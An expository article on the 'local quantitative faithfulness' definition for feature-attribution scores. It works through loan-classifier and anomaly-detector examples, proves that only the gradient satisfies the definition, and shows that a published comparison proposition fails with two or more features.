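# Local quantitative faithfulness: when feature-attribution scores correctly predict small changes in a classifier's output

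## What does a feature-attribution score say about a classifier?

A feature-attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving a score to each part of the input, such as each pixel of an image or each entry on a loan application. The score is meant to show how much that part mattered. Researchers have proposed dozens of such methods, which often give different scores for the same output. One common requirement is faithfulness, which means roughly that the scores should describe what the model does. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) defined a precise version, local quantitative faithfulness, for classifiers with continuous numerical inputs. It requires the scores to predict how the output changes when the input changes slightly, with an error that shrinks to zero faster than the change in the input.

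### Classifiers and scores

A classifier assigns inputs to classes. A bank's classifier might sort loan applicants into those who will repay and those who will not. Each input is a vector x = (x₁, …, x_k), an ordered list of numbers called features, such as income or existing debt. A feature is continuous if it can take any value in some range, so it can change by a very small amount. A probabilistic classifier returns a probability for each class, and these probabilities add up to 1. The bank can decide by taking the most probable class or by setting a threshold, for example lending only when the probability of repayment exceeds 0.7.

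Attribution deals with one class at a time. Here the class is "repays", and C(x) is the probability that the classifier gives it at input x. An attribution method is a function that takes x and returns a vector s(x) with one score per feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe such a vector as a distribution of credit or blame for the prediction. The definition of an attribution method doesn't require the scores to mean anything, so a function that returned random numbers would qualify.

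Suppose a classifier gives a 0.62 probability of repayment for an applicant who earns 40 thousand dollars and owes 10 thousand, and an attribution method scores income at +0.008 and debt at −0.015. A reader can conclude from the signs alone that more income raises the probability and more debt lowers it. The reader can also treat the scores as rates, so that an extra thousand dollars of income adds about 0.008 to the probability and an extra thousand of debt subtracts about 0.015. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) interprets its scores both ways, using the sign for the direction of a feature's effect and the absolute value for its size.

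Scores can have the correct signs but give the wrong rates. Scores of +0.8 and −0.0001, for example, have the same signs as the original scores, so they predict direction equally well. But read as rates, they imply that another thousand dollars of income would raise the probability from 0.62 to 1.42, which is impossible. Rates also depend on units. If the bank records income in single dollars, the original income score of 0.008 becomes 0.000008, although the classifier treats every applicant the same. So the original scores show only that a thousand dollars of debt changes this applicant's output more than a thousand dollars of income does, not that debt matters more in general.

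### Small changes and the gradient

A perturbation is the vector h of changes made to the input. If the applicant's income rises by 2 thousand and the debt falls by 1 thousand, then h = (2, −1) and the new input is x + h. The predicted change in the classifier's output is the sum of each score times the change in its feature, written h·s(x). In this example, it is 2 × 0.008 + (−1) × (−0.015) = 0.031. The norm of the perturbation, ‖h‖, measures its overall size and is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which here is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. A small perturbation is one with a small norm.

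Potyka and colleagues work through a classifier with one feature, of the kind that might be used to detect anomalies. The feature x is how far an observation is above or below the average, and the output is C(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x²)). The output is 0.5 at x = 0 and rises towards 1 as x moves away from zero in either direction. To find the correct rate at x = −0.5, where the output is about 0.5622, we can increase x by steps of various sizes and divide each change in output by the step that produced it.

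| Step h | Output at −0.5 + h | Change in output | Change per unit of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.7311 | +0.1689 | +0.113 |
| 0.5 | 0.5000 | −0.0622 | −0.124 |
| 0.1 | 0.5399 | −0.0223 | −0.223 |
| 0.01 | 0.5597 | −0.0024 | −0.244 |
| 0.001 | 0.5619 | −0.0002 | −0.246 |

The ratios in the last column settle near −0.246, which is their limit. They get as close to this limit as we like if the step is small enough. The ratio is undefined when the step is exactly zero, because it would be zero divided by zero.

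The derivative is the limit of the change in output per unit of change in the feature, as the change in the feature shrinks to zero. When there are several features, the partial derivative for one feature is this limit with the others held fixed. The gradient g(x) is the vector of partial derivatives at x. For the loan classifier, the gradient has an entry for income with debt held fixed and an entry for debt with income held fixed. Baehrens and colleagues proposed the gradient of the class probability as an explanation, and Potyka and colleagues call this method gradient scoring.

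The table also shows why such scores must be described as local. At −0.5 the derivative is negative, and any increase smaller than 1 lowers the output. An increase of 1.5 moves the feature past zero to 1 and raises the output, so no single sign is right for every step. If the input were −0.1, a negative score would give the right direction only for increases below 0.2. A local statement therefore concerns one input and sufficiently small changes to it, and how small they must be depends on the input.

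Researchers also call an explanation "local" when it applies to one input, and "global" when it applies to the whole model. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species, and computed explanations from the gradient of a smooth approximation of it. The explanations pointed to petals smaller than those of *versicolor* for *Iris setosa*, and to larger ones for *Iris virginica*. A single petal-size score for all the flowers would have to combine these opposite effects. Only a model with uniform behaviour, such as a linear function, has the same rates of change everywhere.

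### Why "faithful to the model" needed a definition

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, surveyed work on language models and found "no consistent and formal definition of faithfulness". Informally, they call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but does not reflect how the model reached its output, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

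Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the features. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) conclude that although all these methods are meant to show which features are important, their results differ too much for them all to be formalising the same concept.

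Researchers often measured faithfulness using a simple model that imitates the classifier near one input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which samples altered versions of the input, records the classifier's outputs on them, and fits a simple model to those outputs. The simple model is usually linear, with its coefficients serving as the scores. The paper measured unfaithfulness as the squared difference between the two models' outputs, with more weight on samples close to the input.

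*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) made the test stricter by checking the stand-in at fresh points around the input x. Accuracy at x alone is not enough, because a stand-in that always returns C(x), with a coefficient of zero on every feature, is perfectly accurate there but useless for predicting any change.

Potyka and colleagues object that accuracy at nearby points is still not enough. Their example is a credit-scoring dataset in which creditworthiness correlates strongly with income and most people from one ethnic group have low incomes. A model trained on these data may give everyone in that group a low score. A stand-in that puts all its weight on income and none on ethnicity can still match the model well, so anyone who reads its coefficients will think the model is unbiased.

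In an invented example, 10 of 100 applicants belong to the group, and 9 of those 10 have low incomes. The model gives group members an output of 0.2 whatever they earn, and gives everyone else 0.2 for a low income and 0.8 for a high one. A stand-in that returns 0.2 for low incomes and 0.8 for high incomes agrees with the model on 99 of the 100 applicants. It is wrong only about the high earner from the group, the person whom the bias visibly harms. The stand-in would also mislead the other nine group members into thinking that a higher income would get them the loan, when under the bank's model it would not.

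The strength of this objection depends on the sampling. A test that varied ethnicity independently of income would include more high-earning group members, and the stand-in's error would grow. Potyka and colleagues note that the problem gets worse when the samples follow the distribution of the data, a choice others favour because it avoids unrealistic inputs. They object more broadly that the verdict depends on how the tester defines the neighbourhood and draws the samples. Because ethnicity is a category and the definition they go on to give covers only continuous features, the example is an argument against accuracy as a criterion, but the new definition does not resolve it.

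### Faithful to the model, whatever the model is like

Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model. If the bank's model penalises an ethnic group, a faithful explanation will show the penalty, and showing it is not a flaw in the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore insist that wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. They also advise against testing faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, because the ratings measure plausibility.

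*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explaining a model from using it to learn about the world. Rejected loan applicants want to know what would change the bank's decision, so they need an explanation of the bank's own model. Cancer researchers who fit a model to gene measurements use it only as a means to understand the biology. For the loan case, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict default on data from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features first with scores that credit only the features the model uses, then with scores that spread credit over correlated features. When they set the top-ranked features to their average values one after another, the predicted risk of default fell much further under the first ranking. This test measured only the model's output, since changing the inputs did not change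 any applicant's real chance of repaying.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that a correct description of a model can mislead about the world. Following a recommendation to "increase salary" may turn a loan rejection into an approval without making default any less likely. The paper also gives a small mathematical example. Let Y be the quantity to predict, let X₂ be a feature unrelated to Y, and let the other feature be X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear model adds the two features and recovers Y exactly. Raising X₂ by one in the model's input, with X₁ fixed, raises the output by one, so a score of 1 for X₂ is the right rate. Yet X₂ on its own carries no information about Y. If X₂ rose by one in the world, X₁ would fall by one and the output would not change.

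For some purposes, however, the model itself is what matters. US lenders must give reasons when they deny credit, and the official interpretation of the rule, quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender therefore owes the applicant an accurate account of its model even if the model is bad.

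### Direction and size

Potyka and colleagues wanted requirements that one could test, or even prove, for a given attribution method. They proposed one for each of the two readings of a score, direction and size. Qualitative faithfulness requires the output to rise and fall with a feature whose score is positive, and to move in the opposite direction to a feature whose score is negative. Quantitative faithfulness requires the magnitude of the score to reflect the feature's impact on the output. They concede that "impact" could mean several things and choose to read it as a rate, so that C(x + h) ≈ C(x) + h·s(x) for a small perturbation h. They consider differentiable classifiers, whose output is almost linear close to any given input.

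Shanklin and colleagues observe that people may read the same vector of scores as a prediction of changes, a ranking of the features, or a selection of a few of them, and that requiring faithfulness does not by itself specify which reading is meant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that most treatments still define faithfulness informally or through particular tests. The 2022 definition treats the scores as predictions of change, so scores intended only as a ranking can fail it and still rank the features correctly.

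## Why must the error shrink faster than the input change?

Potyka and colleagues begin with the informal demand that C(x + h) ≈ C(x) + h·s(x) when the perturbation h is small. To check a method against this demand, we need to know what ≈ means. If we read it in the natural way, as saying that the two sides get as close together as we like when h is small enough, then every possible vector of scores meets the demand.

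### Why the informal demand excludes nothing

For example, a logistic regression classifier for loans might use two features, income x₁ and debt x₂, each in some convenient unit. It computes 2x₁ − x₂ and converts this to a probability of repayment with the logistic function, so C(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(2x₁ − x₂))). For an applicant at x = (1, 1), the output is 0.7311.

In a logistic regression, each partial derivative is the feature's weight multiplied by the slope of the logistic function at that point. The weights here are 2 and −1, and the slope is 0.7311 × (1 − 0.7311), or about 0.197. The gradient at (1, 1) is therefore about (0.393, −0.197).

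Suppose the applicant's income rises and the debt stays the same. The table compares the correct income score, 0.393, with two bad ones, 0 and 100. The last three columns give the actual change in output minus the change each score predicts.

| Rise in income | Actual change in output | Gap with score 0.393 | Gap with score 0 | Gap with score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0375 | −0.0019 | 0.0375 | −9.96 |
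| 0.01 | 0.0039 | −0.00002 | 0.0039 | −0.996 |
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | −0.0000002 | 0.0004 | −0.0996 |

A score of 100 implies that a rise of 0.1 in income adds 10 to a probability, which is impossible. Yet the gap between the predicted and actual change still shrinks towards zero as the rise gets smaller, and it is below 0.001 for any rise smaller than 0.00001. A score of 0 gives an even smaller gap, although it implies that income has no effect.

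The gap also tends to 0 for any continuous classifier and any scores. It is the difference between the output change C(x + h) − C(x) and the predicted change h·s(x). As h tends to 0, the output change tends to 0 by continuity. The predicted change also tends to 0, because |h·s(x)| is at most ‖h‖ times ‖s(x)‖, and the scores s(x) stay fixed while h shrinks. Since both changes tend to 0, so does their difference. This argument requires no particular property of the scores, so Potyka and colleagues call the informal demand "trivially satisfied".

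With one feature, the graph of the classifier is a curve, and a score is the slope of a straight line through the curve at x. Calculus notes from the University of British Columbia point out that the gap between a curve and its tangent line goes to zero as the input approaches the point of contact. The calculation needs only continuity, so the gap also goes to zero for any other line through that point, however steep.

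The informal demand would exclude the score of 100 if it set specific numbers, such as a gap below 0.01 for every change of size up to 0.1. But which scores pass would then depend on the numbers chosen. Potyka and colleagues raise a similar objection to measuring a stand-in model's accuracy in a neighbourhood. Averaging the squared gap over ever smaller perturbations, a limiting case of the measure called infidelity, doesn't distinguish good scores from bad ones, because the average tends to zero for any scores.

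### Dividing the error by the size of the change

The gap in the table is the approximation error, e(h) = C(x + h) − C(x) − h·s(x), which is negative when the scores predict too large a rise in the output. To make the demand non-trivial, Potyka and colleagues require e(h) to tend to 0 faster than h does, so that e(h)/‖h‖ also tends to 0.

The scores (0.5, −0.197) are wrong in a less obvious way than a score of 100. They have the right signs and the right value for debt, but they overstate the effect of income. Only income changes in the next table, so ‖h‖ is the rise in income.

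| Rise in income | e(h), gradient | e(h)/‖h‖, gradient | e(h), wrong scores | e(h)/‖h‖, wrong scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.00186 | −0.0186 | −0.0125 | −0.125 |
| 0.01 | −0.000018 | −0.0018 | −0.00109 | −0.109 |
| 0.001 | −0.00000018 | −0.0002 | −0.000107 | −0.107 |

Both errors tend to zero, but when the rise in income is ten times smaller, the gradient's error is about a hundred times smaller and the error of the wrong scores is only about ten times smaller. Dividing by ‖h‖ separates the two cases because it gives the error per unit of input change, which tends to the true rate minus the score. This limit is 0 for the gradient and 0.393 − 0.5 = −0.107 for the wrong scores.

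Dividing the error by a different power of ‖h‖ would put the boundary between correct and wrong scores in the wrong place. If the divisor were the square root of ‖h‖, the ratios for the wrong scores would be −0.040, −0.011 and −0.003, which tend to 0. Every score vector would then qualify for a differentiable classifier, because near the input the error is at most roughly a constant times ‖h‖. Requiring only that e(h)/‖h‖ stay bounded would accept every score vector for the same reason.

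If the error were divided by ‖h‖², even the correct rates of change would fail the test. In the example, the gradient's ratio would approach about −0.18 instead of zero, because the logistic function is curved at this point and a linear prediction can't match the curvature. Only inputs where the curvature is zero, such as those with 2x₁ = x₂, would pass this stricter test.

Dividing the error by the actual change in output would give a percentage error, which can stay large even for a correct score when the output barely changes. In the anomaly detector C(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x²)), the correct score at x = 0 is 0, because the output is at its minimum there. A small step h raises the output by about h²/4 while the score predicts no change, so the percentage error is 100% however small the step is. Dividing by the input change instead gives about h/4 for positive steps, which tends to 0, as it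 should for a correct score.

### The definition in full

Potyka and colleagues call an attribution method locally quantitatively faithful to a classifier if the following holds for every input x, every class, every feature index i and every perturbation h for which x + h is still a possible input:

C(x + h) = C(x) + h·s(x) + e(h), where e(h)/‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0.

Any attribution scores satisfy the equation, because e(h) is defined as whatever makes the two sides equal. Only the limit restricts the scores, by requiring the error e(h) to shrink faster than the input change h as h approaches zero.

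The limit must hold at every input, so faithfulness is a property of the method, not of a single explanation. A method that returned (0.393, −0.197) for every applicant would give the right rates at (1, 1) but the wrong ones at (0, 0), where the logistic function is steeper and the gradient is (0.5, −0.25). The income score of 0.5 from the table is therefore correct for an applicant at (0, 0). The limit applies to each input separately, and the error e(h) is a different function of h at each one.

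"Every class" means that a method must also give correct rates for the classes the classifier did not predict. The loan classifier gives default a probability of 1 − C(x). If the scores for repayment are s(x), then using −s(x) as the scores for default gives an error of −e(h), so the ratio tends to 0 for both classes or for neither. A method that returned (0.393, −0.197) for both classes would fail, because its scores would imply that higher income makes default more likely.

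"Every feature index i" has no effect, because i doesn't appear in the equation. The equation covers all the features together.

The condition on h restricts the test to inputs that the classifier can receive. If income cannot be negative, for example, the test covers only increases in income for an applicant with no income. The condition also excludes h = 0.

The same condition defines differentiability in calculus. The University of Toronto's *2.1 Differentiation of Real-valued Functions* calls a function f differentiable at x if there is a vector m for which f(x + h) = f(x) + m·h + E(h), with E(h)/|h| tending to 0, and it calls m the gradient. The 2022 definition uses the scores s(x) as m. If the classifier is differentiable, the gradient therefore satisfies the definition, and the next section proves that no other scores do.

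Conditions of this kind are rare in the literature on attribution. Sarpong and Commey list 17 properties that researchers have proposed for attribution methods, and none of them sets a rate at which a prediction error must shrink. The similar-sounding property "local accuracy" requires the scores to sum to the output at x minus the output at a reference input. If the reference for the loan applicant is (0, 0), where the output is 0.5, the scores must add up to about 0.231, so the scores (100, −99.769) would satisfy it. Two other properties on the list, continuity and Lipschitz stability, limit how much the scores may change when the input changes slightly. A method that gave every applicant the same scores would satisfy both.

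### Changes to several features at once

Potyka and colleagues state the informal requirement first for changes to one feature at a time, then for a vector of changes. The vector form matters because income and debt can change together, and a reader will naturally add the predicted effects. If both rise by 0.1, the gradient predicts an increase of 0.0197 in the probability of repayment, and the actual increase is 0.0192. This perturbation has norm 0.141, so the error ratio is −0.0033.

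With several features, the error ratio can depend on the direction of the change. The wrong scores (0.5, −0.197) have a limiting ratio of −0.107 when only income rises and −0.076 when both features rise equally. When only debt changes, the ratio tends to 0 because the debt score is correct, so a test that varied only debt would miss the error in the income score.

The dependence on direction also explains why the definition subtracts the predicted change before dividing. With a single feature, the definition could require the output change divided by h to tend to the score. With two features, h is a vector, and the limit of the output change divided by its norm depends on the direction of h. In the loan example, the limit is 0.393 when only income rises, −0.197 when only debt rises, and 0 when debt rises twice as fast as income, since 2x₁ − x₂ then stays the same. The University of Toronto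 illustrates the problem with the simple function f(x, y) = x, which would count as non-differentiable if this ratio had to have a single limit.

Checking each feature separately is not enough, because the effects may not add up when several features change at once. A standard example is the function f(x, y) = xy/√(x² + y²), with the value 0 at the origin. Adding 0.5 makes it a valid probability for all inputs within a distance of 1 from the origin. If only x or only y changes from zero, the product xy stays at 0 and so does f. Both partial derivatives at the origin are therefore 0, and the scores (0, 0) predict every single-feature change exactly.

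The scores are exact when either feature changes alone, but they also predict no change when both features increase by t. In that case the function becomes t²/(√2·t) = t/√2, so the error is t/√2. The norm of the perturbation is √2·t, so the ratio of the error to the input change is 1/2, whatever the value of t. At t = 0.1 the output goes from 0.5 to about 0.571, and at t = 0.001 it goes from 0.5 to about 0.5007. The error shrinks with t, as it must for a continuous function, but no faster than the input change.

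Checking the error along every straight line is still not enough. One of the University of Toronto's exercises uses f(x, y) = x³y/(x⁴ + y²), again with the value 0 at the origin. Along any straight line through the origin, the change in f divided by the distance travelled tends to 0, so the scores (0, 0) look correct. But along the curve y = x², f equals x/2. At the point (0.1, 0.01), the error is 0.05 and the norm of the input change is about 0.1005, a ratio of 0.498. At (0.01, 0.0001), the ratio is 0.49998. UCLA's *32. Differentiation of Multivariate Functions* gives a similar example, in which the rates along straight lines add up as they would for a linear function. The definition excludes such cases because its limit covers every perturbation of a given small size at once, whatever path x + h takes to x.

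These functions are unusual because their partial derivatives exist at the origin but jump as soon as the input leaves it. For xy/√(x² + y²), the partial derivative with respect to x is 0 at the origin and 1 at every point just above it on the y-axis. A function is differentiable at x if its partial derivatives exist around x and are continuous at x (UCLA). For a classifier that meets this condition, correct single-feature rates guarantee correct predictions for joint changes.

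The logistic classifier meets this condition, and the limit can also be verified directly. The classifier's output depends only on 2x₁ − x₂, which changes by at most √5‖h‖. The second derivative of the logistic function, which measures how sharply the curve bends, never exceeds 0.0963 in absolute value. By Taylor's theorem, the error in the gradient's prediction is at most half of 0.0963 × 5 × ‖h‖², or about 0.24‖h‖². Dividing by ‖h‖ leaves at most about 0.24‖h‖, which tends to 0 and is the same bound for every direction of h. A table of ratios can suggest this limit but not prove it, because it covers only a few perturbations.

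### The choice of norm makes no difference

We can measure the size of a perturbation by the usual Euclidean norm, the sum of the absolute changes, or the largest absolute change. For h = (2, −1), these norms are about 2.24, 3 and 2. The definition works with any of them, so it doesn't specify one. The next table gives the error ratio under each norm when income and debt rise by the same amount.

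| Scores | Rise in each feature | Sum of changes | Euclidean norm | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.1 | −0.0023 | −0.0033 | −0.0046 |
| Gradient | 0.01 | −0.00023 | −0.00032 | −0.00045 |
| Wrong scores | 0.1 | −0.056 | −0.079 | −0.111 |
| Wrong scores | 0.01 | −0.054 | −0.076 | −0.107 |

The choice of norm affects the size of the ratios but not whether they tend to zero. With k features, the largest absolute change is at most the Euclidean norm, which is at most the sum of the absolute changes, which is at most k times the largest. Switching between these norms therefore changes a ratio by at most a factor of k, so a ratio that tends to zero under one of them tends to zero under all three.

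The same holds for any two norms on vectors with finitely many entries. There are positive constants m and M such that the second norm of h always lies between m and M times the first. Dividing |e(h)| by the second norm therefore gives between 1/M and 1/m times the result of dividing it by the first, so if either ratio tends to 0, the other does too. UCLA uses this fact to show that differentiability does not depend on the norm. With infinitely many features the argument can fail, because constants such as k have no upper limit.

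Under this requirement, the choice of units also has no effect on whether the scores are faithful. Switching from thousands of dollars to single dollars divides the income score by 1,000 but multiplies the income entry of h by 1,000, so e(h) stays the same. Only ‖h‖ changes, and its new value is another norm of the old perturbation.

For a perturbation of fixed size, the choice of norm can greatly affect the ratio of error to input change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If they all change by the same amount, the Euclidean norm of the change is about 388 times the largest single change, so dividing the error by the largest change gives a ratio about 388 times as big as dividing it by the Euclidean norm. Anyone who reports such a ratio for a real perturbation should say which norm they used.

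### No fixed rate and no fixed radius

Before stating the definition, Potyka and colleagues ask for an error that goes to zero "significantly faster" than h. The formal condition requires only that the error shrink faster than ‖h‖, by any margin.

The error often shrinks much faster than the input change. Michigan State University's *2.9 Linear Approximation* notes that the error of a tangent line is usually proportional to the square of the step. In the logistic example, the error is about −0.18 times the square of the rise in income.

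The ratio of the error to |h| must tend to 0, but it can do so slowly. For example, a score of 0 satisfies this condition for the one-feature classifier C(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−|x|^1.5)) at x = 0. The error is about |h|^1.5/4, so the ratio is about √|h|/4, which is 0.025 for a step of 0.01 and 0.0025 for a step of 0.0001. The step must shrink a hundredfold for the ratio to shrink tenfold. An error of |h|/ln(1/|h|) is also allowed, although its ratio tends to 0 even more slowly, from about 0.072 at a step of 10^−6 to 0.036 at 10^−12.

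The limit means that for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a radius δ > 0 such that |e(h)| is at most ε‖h‖ whenever ‖h‖ is below δ. The definition doesn't fix this radius, which may be tiny and may depend on the tolerance, the input and the class. For the loan applicant at (1, 1), the gradient meets a tolerance of 0.01 within a radius of about 0.04. The wrong scores don't meet a tolerance of 0.1 within any radius, because the ratio of their error to the size of the change stays near −0.107 however small the rise in income is.

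Suppose a second bank's classifier computes 20x₁ − 10x₂ − 9 before applying the logistic function. The applicant at (1, 1) gets the same output of 0.7311, but the gradient is ten times as large, about (3.93, −1.97). With the same tolerance of 0.01, the radius is about 0.0004, a hundred times smaller than for the first bank. Gradient scores are locally quantitatively faithful to both classifiers, but they would badly mislead an applicant at the second bank who used them to predict the effect of a 0.1 rise in income. The scores predict that the probability will go up by 0.39, which would take it above 1, but it actually goes up by about 0.22. To work out how far to trust the scores, the applicant also needs to know how quickly the gradient changes around the input.

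## Which scores satisfy the definition?

Potyka and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4 that, for a differentiable classifier, the gradient is the only vector of scores that satisfies the definition. The result holds at every input and for every class, so a method that returns anything other than the gradient at even one input is not locally quantitatively faithful.

### The proof

Suppose the classifier is differentiable at x. Then by definition there is a vector m for which

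C(x + h) = C(x) + h·m + E(h), with E(h)/‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0.

Now let only feature i change, by an amount t. The predicted change h·m becomes t·mᵢ, and ‖h‖ becomes |t|. Subtracting C(x) and dividing by t gives

(C(x + h) − C(x))/t = mᵢ + E(h)/t.

As t tends to 0, the last term vanishes, so the change in output per unit change in feature i tends to mᵢ. That limit is the partial derivative for feature i. The same holds for every feature, so m is the gradient g(x), and the gradient satisfies the definition.

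No other scores satisfy the definition. Any scores s(x) that satisfy it meet the same condition that m met, so the same steps show that each score sᵢ(x) equals the partial derivative for feature i. For the loan applicant at (1, 1), when only income changes, the change in the probability of repayment per unit of income tends to 0.393 as the change in income shrinks to zero. An income score of 0.5 fails the definition because it would require this ratio to tend to 0.5 instead.

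This second half of the proof uses only changes to one feature at a time, so each feature must be able to either increase or decrease while the others stay fixed. If an applicant has no income, for example, income can only increase, but those increases are enough to determine the income score.

Groisser (2012), in *What does "differentiable" mean?*, proves uniqueness by comparing two candidates. If the scores s and w both satisfy the definition, their predictions for a perturbation h differ by h·(w − s). Both prediction errors vanish faster than ‖h‖, so this difference must too. But if h points in the direction of w − s, the difference is exactly ‖w − s‖ times ‖h‖, however small h is. It can vanish faster than ‖h‖ only if ‖w − s‖ is zero, so s and w must be the same vector. The textbook section *The derivative* gives a version of this argument for functions with several outputs, which would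 cover all of a classifier's class probabilities.

Neither proof uses any fact about classifiers. Proposition 4 applies a standard theorem of calculus, the uniqueness of the derivative, to a function whose output is a probability. Anyone who objects to using the gradient as the score must therefore object to the definition.

### Comparing the gradient's error with other errors

Proposition 5, which is meant to show how much better the gradient is than other scores, is false as written when there are two or more features. The proposition is that the gradient's error divided by the error of any other score tends to 0 as h tends to 0.

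Write e_g(h) for the error of the gradient and e_s(h) for the error of some other scores s at the same input:

e_g(h) = C(x + h) − C(x) − h·g

e_s(h) = C(x + h) − C(x) − h·s

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the classifier's outputs and leaves

e_s(h) = e_g(h) + h·(g − s).

The error of the other scores is therefore the gradient's own error, which comes from the classifier's curvature, plus an error from the mistake in the scores, which grows in proportion to the length of the step. If we divide the total by ‖h‖ and let h shrink along a fixed unit vector u, the first part goes to 0 and u·(g − s) remains. This formula explains the limits found earlier for the wrong loan scores (0.5, −0.197), including the limit of 0 when only debt changes.

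With one feature, the proposition holds whenever the score s differs from the gradient g. The second part of the score's error is then h(g − s), which is zero only if h is zero. As h tends to 0, the score's error divided by h tends to g − s, while the gradient's error divided by h tends to 0.

With two features, the two errors are identical whenever h is orthogonal to g − s, because h·(g − s) is then zero. In the loan example, the debt score −0.197 is the rounded partial derivative. With the exact value, g − s is about (−0.107, 0), so any change to debt alone is orthogonal to it. When debt x₂ alone rises by 0.1, the output falls from 0.7311 to 0.7109. Both sets of scores predict a fall of 0.0197, and both have an error of −0.00045. When debt rises by 0.01, both errors are −0.0000045. The ratio of the two errors is 1 at every step size, so it doesn't tend to 0.

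The published proof mistakenly treats "does not tend to 0" as if it meant "stays away from 0". If s is wrong, then e_s(h)/‖h‖ does not tend to 0, so some arbitrarily small perturbations h keep the ratio above a fixed positive number. Other small perturbations can still bring the ratio as close to 0 as we like, so there may not be a positive lower bound for all sufficiently small perturbations, which the proof needs.

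The wrong scores can predict more accurately than the gradient. The next table shows the size of the gradient's error divided by that of the wrong scores' error, so a number above 1 means the wrong scores are more accurate.

| Step t | Income rises by t | Debt rises by t | Debt rises by t, income falls by t/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.148 | 1 | 75 |
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 1 | 0.115 |
| 0.001 | 0.0017 | 1 | 0.010 |

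In the last column, a step of 0.1 gives the gradient an error of −0.00054 and the wrong scores an error of −0.000007, because the wrong income score happens to offset most of the curvature. The wrong scores lose this advantage along this direction as the step shrinks, but regain it along a slightly different one. They are exact when debt rises by 0.1 and income falls by about 0.0051, and also when debt rises by 0.01 and income falls by about 0.00004. So no radius is small enough for the gradient always to predict better than these scores.

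### Two ways to repair the comparison

One repair is to fix the direction before shrinking the step. Let h = tu, where u has length 1 and is not orthogonal to g − s. As t tends to 0, e_g(tu)/t tends to 0 and e_s(tu)/t tends to u·(g − s), which is not zero. The ratio of the gradient's error to the error of s therefore tends to 0. This result applies to the first and last columns of the table but not the middle one. When u is nearly orthogonal to g − s, the step must be smaller before the gradient has the smaller error.

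Directions nearly orthogonal to g − s are common when there are many features. In an image with 150,528 input values, a random direction typically has a component along g − s of only about 1/388 of its length. The error in the scores then outweighs the curvature only when the step is very small.

The other repair compares worst-case errors. Let M_g(r) be the gradient's largest absolute error over all perturbations of norm r, and let M_s(r) be the corresponding maximum for the other scores. If the classifier can receive all the perturbed inputs, then M_g(r)/M_s(r) tends to 0 as r tends to 0.

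To prove this, let h be the perturbation of norm r that points along g − s. Then h·(g − s) equals r‖g − s‖, and the gradient's error can offset at most M_g(r) of it, so M_s(r) is at least r‖g − s‖ − M_g(r). M_g(r)/r tends to 0 because the limit in the definition covers every direction at once. The lower bound on M_s(r)/r therefore tends to ‖g − s‖, which is positive.

In the loan example with r = 0.1, the largest error is about 0.0023 for the gradient and 0.0127 for the wrong scores, so the gradient's largest error is about 18% of the wrong scores'. With r = 0.01, the largest errors are about 0.000023 and 0.00109, and the ratio falls to about 2%.

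Both repairs apply only at inputs where s and g differ, so a method that is unfaithful overall can still have the same error as the gradient at some inputs. For example, the method that gives every applicant the scores (0.393, −0.197) is unfaithful, but those scores are the gradient at (1, 1), so its error there equals the gradient's for every perturbation.

### Getting only the direction right

Potyka and colleagues' other requirement, qualitative faithfulness, concerns only the sign of each score. A method is locally qualitatively faithful if, for every input, class and feature with a nonzero score, there is a distance δ > 0 such that the score's sign correctly predicts the direction of the output's change whenever that feature alone increases or decreases by less than δ.

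Global qualitative faithfulness requires the same for changes of any size that lead to a possible input. Neither property restricts features with a score of 0, but strong qualitative faithfulness requires that they have no effect on the output.

Gradient scoring is locally qualitatively faithful to every differentiable classifier, because a correct rate implies a correct direction once the step is small enough. When only feature i changes, by t, the change in output divided by t equals sᵢ + e(h)/t. For a locally quantitatively faithful method, e(h)/t tends to 0 as t tends to 0. If sᵢ is not zero, e(h)/t is therefore smaller in magnitude than sᵢ when t is small enough, and the sum has the same sign as sᵢ. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, use this proof for networks of arguments that support or attack one another,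 where the scores measure how much one argument affects the strength of another.

The anomaly detector C(x) = σ(x²), where σ is the logistic function, shows that the guarantee can fail for large steps. At x = −0.5, the gradient is −0.246, so it predicts that the output will fall as x increases. For a step of 0.5, the error per unit step, e(h)/h, is about 0.122, which is too small to reverse the sign of the predicted change. For a step of 1.5, it is about 0.359, which is large enough that the output rises instead.

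No positive or negative score is globally right for σ(x²) at any input. At −0.5, increasing the feature by less than 1 lowers the output, but increasing it by more than 1 raises it. The same reversal occurs at every other negative input, at twice the distance to zero. At positive inputs, small decreases lower the output, but decreases of more than twice the distance to zero raise it. At 0, the output rises whichever way the feature moves, so any nonzero score wrongly predicts the effect of moving one way, even locally. A score of 0 fails the strong requirement at every input because the feature affects the output. So no attribution method is strongly and globally faithful to this classifier.

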